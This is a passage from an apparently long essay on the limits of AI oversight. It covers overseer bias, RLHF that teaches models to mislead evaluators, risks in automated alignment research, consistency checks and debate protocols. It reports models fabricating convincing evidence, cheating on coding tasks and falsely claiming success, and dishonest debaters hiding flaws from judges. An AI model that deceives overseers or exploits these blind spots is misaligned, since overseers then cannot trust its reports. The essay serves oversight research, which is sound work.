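The reported figure depends on the overseer, not on the system. The strict overseer's figure happens to be accurate for the guessing system, but it would be the same for a flawless system.

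In a sample of 500 answers, the strict overseer's report would usually fall within 0.9 percentage points of 1%. If the overseer examined all 10,000 answers, its report would be much closer to 1% for all three systems. A larger sample reduces noise, the variation from one sample to the next, but it does not reduce bias, the gap between the average report and the truth.

A very small signal does not help much either. If the overseer's advantage on the hardcore set is 0.01 instead of zero, its average approval rates for the correct and guessing systems differ by at most 0.02 points over all questions. Detecting that difference would take about a million checks, even if the overseer knew exactly how a flawless system would score.

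Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Human errors can also lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found this in ratings collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses people rate highly. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random noise, removing them would have moved the averages much less. Nobody has ground truth for these ratings, so the change does not show which majority was right.

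### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose the 10,000 answers came from a trial, and in regular use the share of questions in the hardcore set rises from 2% to 20%. The system is still right outside the set and right half of the time inside it, but its error rate rises from 1% to 10%. The trial's estimate was accurate for the old mix of questions but is a tenth of the true rate for the new one. A good trial can cause this kind of shift, because the organisation may respond by giving the system harder questions.

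Ground-truth checks still give some protection if the shift is limited. If no question becomes more than k times as common as it was in the trial, the error rate can rise by at most a factor of k. In the example k is 10, and the error rate rises by the full factor of 10 because every error lies in the set. If an organisation expects a shift of up to tenfold, 500 clean checks therefore support an upper bound of 6% on the error rate, and it needs 5,000 to bring that bound back to 0.6%.

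If the overseer can recognise the hardcore set, it can estimate the error rate separately inside and outside it. If those rates are 50% and 0%, and the set makes up 20% of the new mix of questions, the new overall error rate is 0.2 × 50% = 10%. The organisation can calculate this without new checks as soon as it notices the new mix. If no test in F distinguishes the questions in the set from the others, the new mix looks like the old one on every test in F, so the overseer gets no warning.

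The verdicts themselves are little help. The strict overseer's rejection rate would rise from 1% to 10%, but it would rise just as much for a flawless system. The lenient overseer would still report no errors.

### Testing the judge first

An organisation can test an overseer before relying on its verdicts by planting questions whose answers the tester already knows. The test needs both correct and wrong answers. If the overseer approves a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, its signal is a − b, and its advantage on a balanced test is half of that.

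The 95% margin of error for an approval rate p measured on n answers is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is ½, where a margin of 5 points requires n = 384. With 384 answers in each of two groups, each approval rate has a margin of at most 5 points, but the difference between the rates has a margin of up to about 7 points. Reducing that to 5 takes about 768 answers per group.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a reviewer that flagged every sentence would have caught all 100 errors. Pooling all the systems' output raised the total to 93, but it would also have pooled their false alarms.

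*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms by giving AI reviewers clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. A panel judged 30% of the reviewers' flags about mathematics false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their flags about general issues. These percentages measure how often a flag is false, not how often a clean paper is flagged.

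A balanced test can also show whether a judge lacks ability or access. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden methodological failures in AI-produced research. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, close to chance. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when auditors also had the files from the work. The extra files enlarged F, and much of the apparent no-signal region disappeared.

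Once the organisation knows a and b, it can correct the overseer's report. If the overseer approves a share A of the system's answers, then

error rate = (a − A) ÷ (a − b)

If an overseer approves 95% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 93% of the system's answers, the implied error rate is (95 − 93)/(95 − 30) = 2/65, or about 3%. This estimate becomes less reliable as the approval rates for correct and wrong answers get closer. If they differ by only 10 points, a one-point mistake in the approval rate for the system's answers moves the estimate by 10 points. If they are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and no sample size helps.

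### Known answers are mostly easy ones

The correction assumes that the overseer catches the system's own errors as often as it catches the planted ones. But most questions with known answers are ones people could already solve. In the worked example, a tester would probably take the planted questions from the 9,800 outside the hardcore set. On those questions, the lenient overseer would approve every correct answer and no wrong one. It would then approve all 10,000 of the system's answers, and the formula would give an error rate of zero instead of 1%.

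Litvak's results show a milder version of this. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If real papers contain more omissions than the test did, the catch rates are too optimistic. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with real ones.

When the correct answers aren't known, spot checks can rely on experts' verdicts, but experts can agree and still be wrong. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, three expert reviewers scored all 280 runs without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Their average pairwise kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.67. That is fairly good agreement, but reviewers can also agree because they share a blind spot. Agreement means even less when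 one judge has seen the other's reasoning. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), 300 people assessed an AI judge's verdicts on 30 scenarios after reading its reasons, and the majority sided with the judge on every scenario. The paper warns that seeing the verdicts first probably anchored them.

There are some partial remedies:

- Some answers arrive later, when an experiment finishes or a forecast comes due. These can include questions that nobody could answer at the time. But if the answers take years, they describe an old system and an old mix of questions.
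- A tester can construct a question from its answer. Anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, even if nobody else can find them. The difficulty is that constructed questions may not resemble the ones that matter.
- Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, with the experts' verdicts as ground truth for testing ways to help the non-experts. They also suggest research problems that people solved after an AI agent's training data ends.

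The last two give evidence about hard questions of a known kind, but applying that evidence to questions no expert can judge is still an extrapolation.

### Selection by approval

Overseers often shape answers as well as grade them, because developers train systems on approval and users throw away outputs that reviewers dislike.

Suppose 90% of a system's drafts are correct, 9% contain an error that the overseer can see, and 1% contain an error that it can't. The organisation discards every draft that the overseer rejects and asks for another. The accepted drafts include 90 correct ones for each one with a hidden error, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the overseer could catch nine in ten of the errors in the original drafts, and it can catch none of those in the accepted drafts. A test with ordinary planted errors would not reveal this change, because the overseer is as good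 at catching them as before.

Selection can also make the answers worse. Suppose drafts with hidden errors look slightly better to the overseer than correct ones, perhaps because they sound more confident, and the organisation keeps the best-looking of several drafts. It then keeps a draft with a hidden error whenever there is one. This happens 9.6% of the time with ten drafts, so selection gains almost nothing, and 63% of the time with a hundred.

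On a hardcore set, training on approval can replace correct answers with wrong ones even if the overseer doesn't prefer wrong answers. In the three-bit example, Checker 1 gave its highest score to a system that repeated the checker's guesses. Training a correct system to maximize that score would therefore lower its accuracy on the set from 100% to 50%.

### People misled by systems trained on approval

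Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens to people. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known answers. For the passages, 35 evaluators saw the model's answer and argument and had three minutes to choose between two options. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

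For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained the model against one of two reward models, which are automatic scorers that imitate human ratings. One was trained on ratings of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how evaluators checked code in a pilot study. The correlations below were calculated from the published error rates using the earlier definition.

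| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved | Correlation of verdicts with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.14 → −0.17 |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.37 → 0.09 |

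Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After training, the evaluators' approval was almost uninformative about correctness in two cases and misleading in the third. The evaluators had not become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more tests. The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model also fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the passages.

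Wen and colleagues add that developers might not notice the problem by spot-checking, because the model can mislead them too. When the researchers trained a model on correctness itself, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The experiment used small models, with seven billion parameters, and only 45 evaluators, who worked under time limits. Untimed readers had supplied the correct answers for the passages, so people could answer the questions given enough time. The experiment therefore shows that training can remove a limited overseer's signal, but not that the questions formed a hardcore set for people in general.

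In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the truth becomes known after the verdict. Their chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. A larger language model supplied the ratings during training, and 200 people then tested the resulting chatbots.

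| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the shopper knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if the product failed the shopper's requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a spot check based on those ratings would have found no difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and their true utility. This supports using answers that arrive later, though the outcome in this experiment was simple and everyone learned it within minutes.

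Explanations can have a similar effect without any training on approval. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's answers, with 25 people per condition, all of whom had a stake in judging correctly. Participants accepted more answers as correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The study defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For a judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, this share equals the system's error rate, so the answers they accept are no more likely to be correct than the rest.

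### Automated safety research

Checking against ground truth is hardest when the question is whether a future AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents help to align their successors. At each stage, humans and the current agents produce research about the next agent and combine it into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the next agent, and it joins the research on its successor.

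Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They argue that the plan could still produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment.

1. The assessment depends on tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of these is deciding what an experiment on a harmless test model implies about a real one. Nobody can measure the real property by deploying a dangerous system to see what it does.
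2. Another such task is combining evidence whose uncertainties are correlated. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If the papers all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, it is 10%.
3. Research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, whoever does it. But the errors of AI agents may be harder to catch. Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers don't see, and agents also make mistakes unlike human ones, such as naming a test file in a way that tells the tested model what the test is for. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are more correlated. They can also produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding.
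4. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon it. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.
5. More human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because approval on these tasks doesn't indicate correctness. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but confirming that it did would require judging the hard tasks. They could also split hard tasks into easier ones, but some of the parts would still need judgment, and someone would have to recombine correlated probabilities.

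Bowkis and colleagues argue for their claim but don't measure it. As evidence that errors already occur, they cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their definition also requires only that human judgment be systematically flawed, which is a weaker condition than human judgment giving no signal. The hardcore lemma doesn't prove their claim, though both describe errors that remain after the overseer has used all its checks.

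A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the team's LessWrong summary, objects that researchers will discount all AI-generated work, since they will know that some of it is bad but not which. A million AI-generated papers might then change people's minds only as much as a few thousand human ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence. This seems right for readers who discount enough, but the right discount depends on how correlated the errors are, which the overseer can't measure on questions without ground truth.

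Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, argues that part of the problem is easier than it looks, because testers can list the situations that matter and measure how many the tests cover. This replaces one overall judgment with many checkable ones. The commenter concedes that this doesn't help with combining correlated evidence, or with a system that behaves differently during tests.

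Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though some kinds of alignment research may be harder to judge than other fields. Bowkis and colleagues attribute that record more to repeated testing than to individual judgment, and note that it is weaker in fields such as psychology, where testing is difficult. On this view, Carlsmith's optimism applies to research whose predictions people can test safely.

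Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects a gradual transition. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says Claude took over more of his team's research during 2025, including almost all of the coding, and argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. He names tasks that need research taste as a possible bottleneck. Gradual change helps if each step reveals the errors of the one before, but an error that no available check detects can persist through many small steps as easily as through one large one.

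Another LessWrong comment is more pessimistic than the paper. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of loans with a formula that used correlations from years when house prices had only risen. Each model fitted its data, but the combined position failed when prices fell. The commenter doubts that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because all of it came from the same conditions. The trial in the worked example has the same weakness, since even a perfect audit of its 10,000 answers describes only the mix of questions in the trial.

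## What proofs, debate and related questions add

The hardcore lemma concerns a judge who sees an input and must give the answer. An overseer can usually also demand evidence, ask the same system related questions, or have a second system argue against the first. A judge who can only guess when working alone may do much better with such help.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Suppose a judge is given the product of two large odd primes and asked whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. No one knows a fast way to find the primes, so assume that no judge in F does noticeably better than guessing. Now suppose the system must attach the two primes to its answer. For 8,051, it supplies 83 and 97. The judge multiplies them, gets 8,051, and checks that 83 leaves a remainder of 3. The judge can now be certain of the answer, even though it still can't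 factor such numbers itself.

Complexity theorists call the pair of primes a certificate, which is extra information that lets a limited judge confirm an answer. No false certificate works here, because a product of two primes has only one factorisation into smaller numbers. The correct, coin-flipping and inverting systems had almost the same record on a hardcore set, but once every answer has to include the factors, the judge can reject every wrong answer.

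This is consistent with the hardcore lemma, whose judges receive only the number. A judge who also receives the factors computes a different function on a different input. Predicting the remainder seems to require finding the primes, but checking it takes only one multiplication once the judge has them.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some setting of a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. A setting that works proves the answer is yes, but there is no known certificate for no that is always short. An overseer can therefore verify every yes by checking the setting the system provides, but may be unable to tell a wrong no from a correct one.

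### What a machine-checked proof leaves to judgment

A mathematical proof is a certificate for a theorem, though most readers may be unable to follow a long one. Proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, let a computer check every step. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding the subject, so it is as reliable for a theorem no human could have proved as for an easy one.

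On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results, after posing it about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that it revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

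Nobody had checked the whole collection by then, so these 17 corrections don't give an error rate, but they do show which problems a formal check can settle. Lean would reject a proof that depends on a sign error, but it would not detect a missing citation or a correct theorem that differs from the one the manuscript claims to prove.

That mismatch is the main thing left to judgment. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement, including every definition it relies on, matches the informal one. A theorem about all whole numbers that are both above 10 and below 5 is true whatever it concludes, because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept its proof. Conflicting hypotheses in a real theorem could be much harder to spot. Still, comparing one page of definitions with a known question is far less work than following a hundred pages of argument.

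Formal checking also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or whether other mathematicians can learn from the proof. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release, had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

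### Many small checks instead of one large one

Where no formal proof exists, a person may still be able to check parts of an argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such checks are enough for a reviewer who makes mistakes. In its protocol, the reviewer asks a language model for one detail at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

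A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model outputs. Random checks can provide that chance. If a conference schedule violates at least one of J requirements, checking one requirement at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J. Rūsiņš Freivalds's simple random test of whether two matrices multiply to a third accepts a wrong product at most half the time.

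Suppose a reviewer using that test makes a mistake on 2% of the checks. A wrong product then passes each check with probability at most 52%, and five in a row with probability at most 3.8%. A correct product passes all five with probability at least 90%. With ten checks, a wrong product passes with probability at most about 0.1%, but the minimum probability that a correct one passes falls to about 82%, because each extra check is another chance for the reviewer to make a mistake.

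The bound of one half holds for every wrong product, so the organisation doesn't need planted errors that resemble the system's own. It still needs to know how often its reviewers get a check wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave that rate to be determined for each application, and their simulations used language models in place of people. They also have to assume that the task breaks into checks a person can carry out, and a question in a no-signal region may not break down that way.

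### Questions whose answers must fit together

An overseer who can't grade one answer may know how two answers should be related. In the three-bit example with a = 1, the correct answer is b XOR c, so flipping c always changes it. The overseer can send the system an input, send it again with c flipped, and check that the two answers differ, without knowing which is right.

| System | Answers to 100 and 101 | Answers to 110 and 111 | Does flipping c change the answer? |
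|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Always |
| Inverts the correct answer | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always |
| Answers b | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Never |
| Flips a coin | Random | Random | Half of the time |

The coin-flipping system has a 1/1,024 chance of passing ten such comparisons in a row. The system that answers b, to which Checker 1 gave its highest score, fails at once. But the inverting system passes every time, because reversing both answers leaves the difference between them unchanged.

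The overseer can catch the inverting system with a different relation. When c = 0, the correct answer is b whether a is 0 or 1, so flipping a should change nothing. The overseer can read a and c, so it can pick an input with c = 0 and flip a. The inverting system outputs b when a = 0 and the opposite of b when a = 1, so its two answers differ. This check works because it links a case the overseer can't judge to one it can, as the clique-counting checks described earlier did. Without such a link, the overseer needs ground truth, though a single known answer with a = 1 would be enough to distinguish the correct system from the inverting one.

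*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to systems whose individual decisions people can't grade. Each check is a rule that if some inputs are related in a certain way, their correct answers must also be related in a certain way. A system that breaks the rule is wrong on at least one of the inputs. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

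The main test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person, which rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet among 200,000 such positions, the engine's rating moved by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Its rating also moved by more than 0.25 after 0.05% of forced moves, where the player had only one legal option.

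Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to increase the inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. So an overseer who samples cases at random can badly underestimate how many failures an adversary would find.

Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, and that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes granted a suspect bail only after the researchers added crimes to their record. The researchers could find both problems without knowing the right forecast or verdict.

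Passing such checks proves much less than failing them. An engine that rated every position 0 would satisfy all the symmetry rules but be useless. Fluri and colleagues chose rules that always hold, so every violation is a real error, but the checks miss errors that break none of these rules.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as another way to help a limited judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and training rewards whichever one the judge favours. They hoped each system would expose the other's mistakes until the dispute came down to a point the judge could settle directly.

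The three-bit example shows why this can work inside a hardcore set. When a = 1, one debater says "b is 1 and c is 0, so the answer is yes". If either bit is misstated, the opponent names it, and the judge reads the disputed bit and decides. The judge has read only a and one other bit, the same as any member of F, yet it is always right if the opponent is honest and competent. The same method settles the parity of a hundred bits. Ninety-nine of those bits were useless to a judge working alone, but with debate the judge needs to read only the one in dispute.

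For longer arguments, the debaters narrow the disagreement in rounds. Suppose the answer comes from a computation of a million steps. One debater states what the computation had produced at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains the mistake. After about 20 rounds of halving, a single step remains, and the judge checks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a dispute over a large code change narrows to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is running in production.

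Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, in principle, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. Complexity theorists believe this class is much larger than what the judge could solve alone. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

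### When neither debater can find the flaw

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that was certainly wrong but whose error nobody could locate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes.

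Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. A fast test proves that it does, so both debaters know the answer. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and no factor above X, so there is none. One of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater could only tell which by learning something about the factors, which nobody knows how to find. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and so on. The claim that finally reaches the judge, such as that a particular small range contains no factor, will almost certainly be true.

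The honest debater can't win by pointing out that an error must exist somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Suppose a correct argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and a judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge can be only 37% sure of the conclusion. In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that the honest side often won only if the judge was at least 99% confident about the last disputed claim, which they thought was unreasonable to expect.

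Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. Their physics examples had no such clue. They also describe a general method in which the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a claim that sounds relevant, would be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. After enough repetitions, the debater has many false claims to build on.

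On a hardcore set, the stronger system knows the answer and the overseer doesn't, whereas in an obfuscated argument everyone may know the answer to the original question, but neither debater can do better than guess where the argument's flaw is. The dishonest debater chose the argument for that reason. Stronger debaters can find the flaws in more arguments, but there will still be some whose flaws they can't find.

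Another possible remedy is for the honest debater to ask related questions whose answers it knows. In the factoring case, it can multiply two primes of its own, show the product to a fresh copy of its opponent, and ask whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy claims that every range is empty, the honest debater can prove it wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the complexity theory of debate, develops this idea and gives cases where it fails. One is the puzzle of finding an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a fixed output, where building a solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. If the questioner may choose the output, building an example is easy, because it can pick an input first and compute the output. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know", which would prove nothing about the original argument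 unless the two questions could be shown to be similar.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a different approach in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026 after finding an error in the main theorem. One debater, the prover, breaks up the question. The other, the estimator, only has to judge how likely each claim is to be true and never has to locate a flaw.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
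2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. It gains or loses according to how far that probability is from the one that the subclaim estimates now imply.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
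5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the subclaim estimates.

The stakes grow each round, so an honest prover who loses money early recovers it when the estimator finally has to agree with the human or contradict itself.

In the factoring example, suppose the prover claims that a number is prime. It splits the possible smaller factors into four ranges, each equally likely to contain one, and makes a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. The fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so the estimator treats exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, and gives each a ¾ probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether ¾ is too high or too low. Since the prover can't find the factor either, the subclaim it picks is true three quarters of the time, and it gains nothing on average.

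The estimator plays the role of the earlier simulator h, and the prover supplies the tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator, not too much larger than the prover, whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the true answers on average. The construction resembles the loop that built h. The indistinguishability that let a wrong system pass the overseer's tests in the earlier sections now stops a dishonest prover from collecting rewards.

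The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by assigning a small probability of error to every step, which puts honest provers at a disadvantage. The theorem therefore assumes that honest arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way.

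If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies. When the errors are spread evenly over those studies, ε = ¼ is enough to overturn the majority every time, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps, one error in a random step is enough to break it, so ρ is 100.

The guarantee has two parts. Suppose the debate has d rounds.

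- An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is ρ-stable, has an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. Both conditions may fail on a small share of questions.
- Against a suitable estimator, any prover's average payoff is at most the share of questions it gets right divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small term η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and nobody can settle the subclaims.

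Together these imply that if the estimator always adapts fully to the prover, the prover does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. But the rewards that distinguish honesty from dishonesty are small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096, so η must be well below that.

This affects the estimator's size. The proof's upper bound on that size grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With four subclaims, 2^(3q) is 4,096 and 1/η² is more than 16 million, so the proof allows the estimator tens of billions of queries to the prover, and more for longer inputs. With 99 subclaims, 2^(3q) alone would be about 10⁸⁹, so each step of an argument can have only a few subclaims.

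Critics of the protocol objected that it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and fragile. The protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as an error on the safe side. They add that the prover needs only one stable argument for each question, and that training would push it to find one. The theorem doesn't establish whether such arguments usually exist, which is an empirical question. The critics thought that later debate experiments had been too small to detect obfuscation.

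Another concern in the same discussion was that the theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The construction in the proof can't be run in practice because every step compares the estimator with the true answers. Training would have to find an estimator about as good by other means.

### Sampling a fragile or a robust argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use a simpler game to obtain stronger guarantees for the same stable problems. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

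Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Checking one of the 66 at random then exposes her with a probability of at least about ¼, even if Bob doesn't know where the errors are. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn the result, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. Bob can object that this argument is too fragile.

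With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob catches a false claim in each run with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024. He needs about 3,000 runs to catch it with 95% probability, whereas a full search would examine 99⁵ subclaims, or about 9.5 billion. For each question, honest play is the best strategy for either debater, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over questions, and only if the estimator adapts to the prover.

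Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for protocols that use human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers. If a problem's best breakdown has sensitivity ρ at each step, such a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a false subclaim. A protocol that needs fewer questions would have to use some structure in how people judge.

Correct but fragile arguments therefore still lose in debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step has to hold, and debate for claims that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

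These debate results all treat the human's verdict on the final subclaim as correct by definition. They apply to a real overseer only if the final subclaims fall outside its no-signal regions. Otherwise, debate replaces one question the overseer can't judge with another.

### Learning to debate in front of an imperfect judge

Debaters may be unable to learn a winning strategy even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who never see the correct answers and don't know the judge's rules, which they have to discover from its verdicts, one question at a time. In some cases two opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to learn from the verdict, rather than to win as opposed debaters do.

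Misjudged rounds can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. For any whole number d above 1, there are problems that the debaters can learn with d mistakes when the judge is always right, but with on the order of d × k mistakes when the judge errs in k rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers and k of them are wrong, the learner makes only a little more than k mistakes. With d = 5 and k = 100, ignoring constants, the debaters make about 500 mistakes and the ordinary learner roughly 130.

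Even an honest debate with a correct verdict can mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has several true arguments that would win, and can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about other matters.

### Two mechanisms behind one result

Sometimes the question is why a system expects a result to look good, rather than whether an answer is right. For example, a system might predict that a plan will make cameras show happy people, either because the people will be happy or because the plan tampers with the cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether there is always an efficient way to tell two such explanations apart by looking inside the system.

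Its model case is the Fermat test for primes, which picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, and so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime passes for a simpler reason, because its only prime factor is itself.

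Someone searching for primes with a rare property using only the Fermat test might end up with a Carmichael number. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to good-looking camera footage, and the Carmichael number to tampering.

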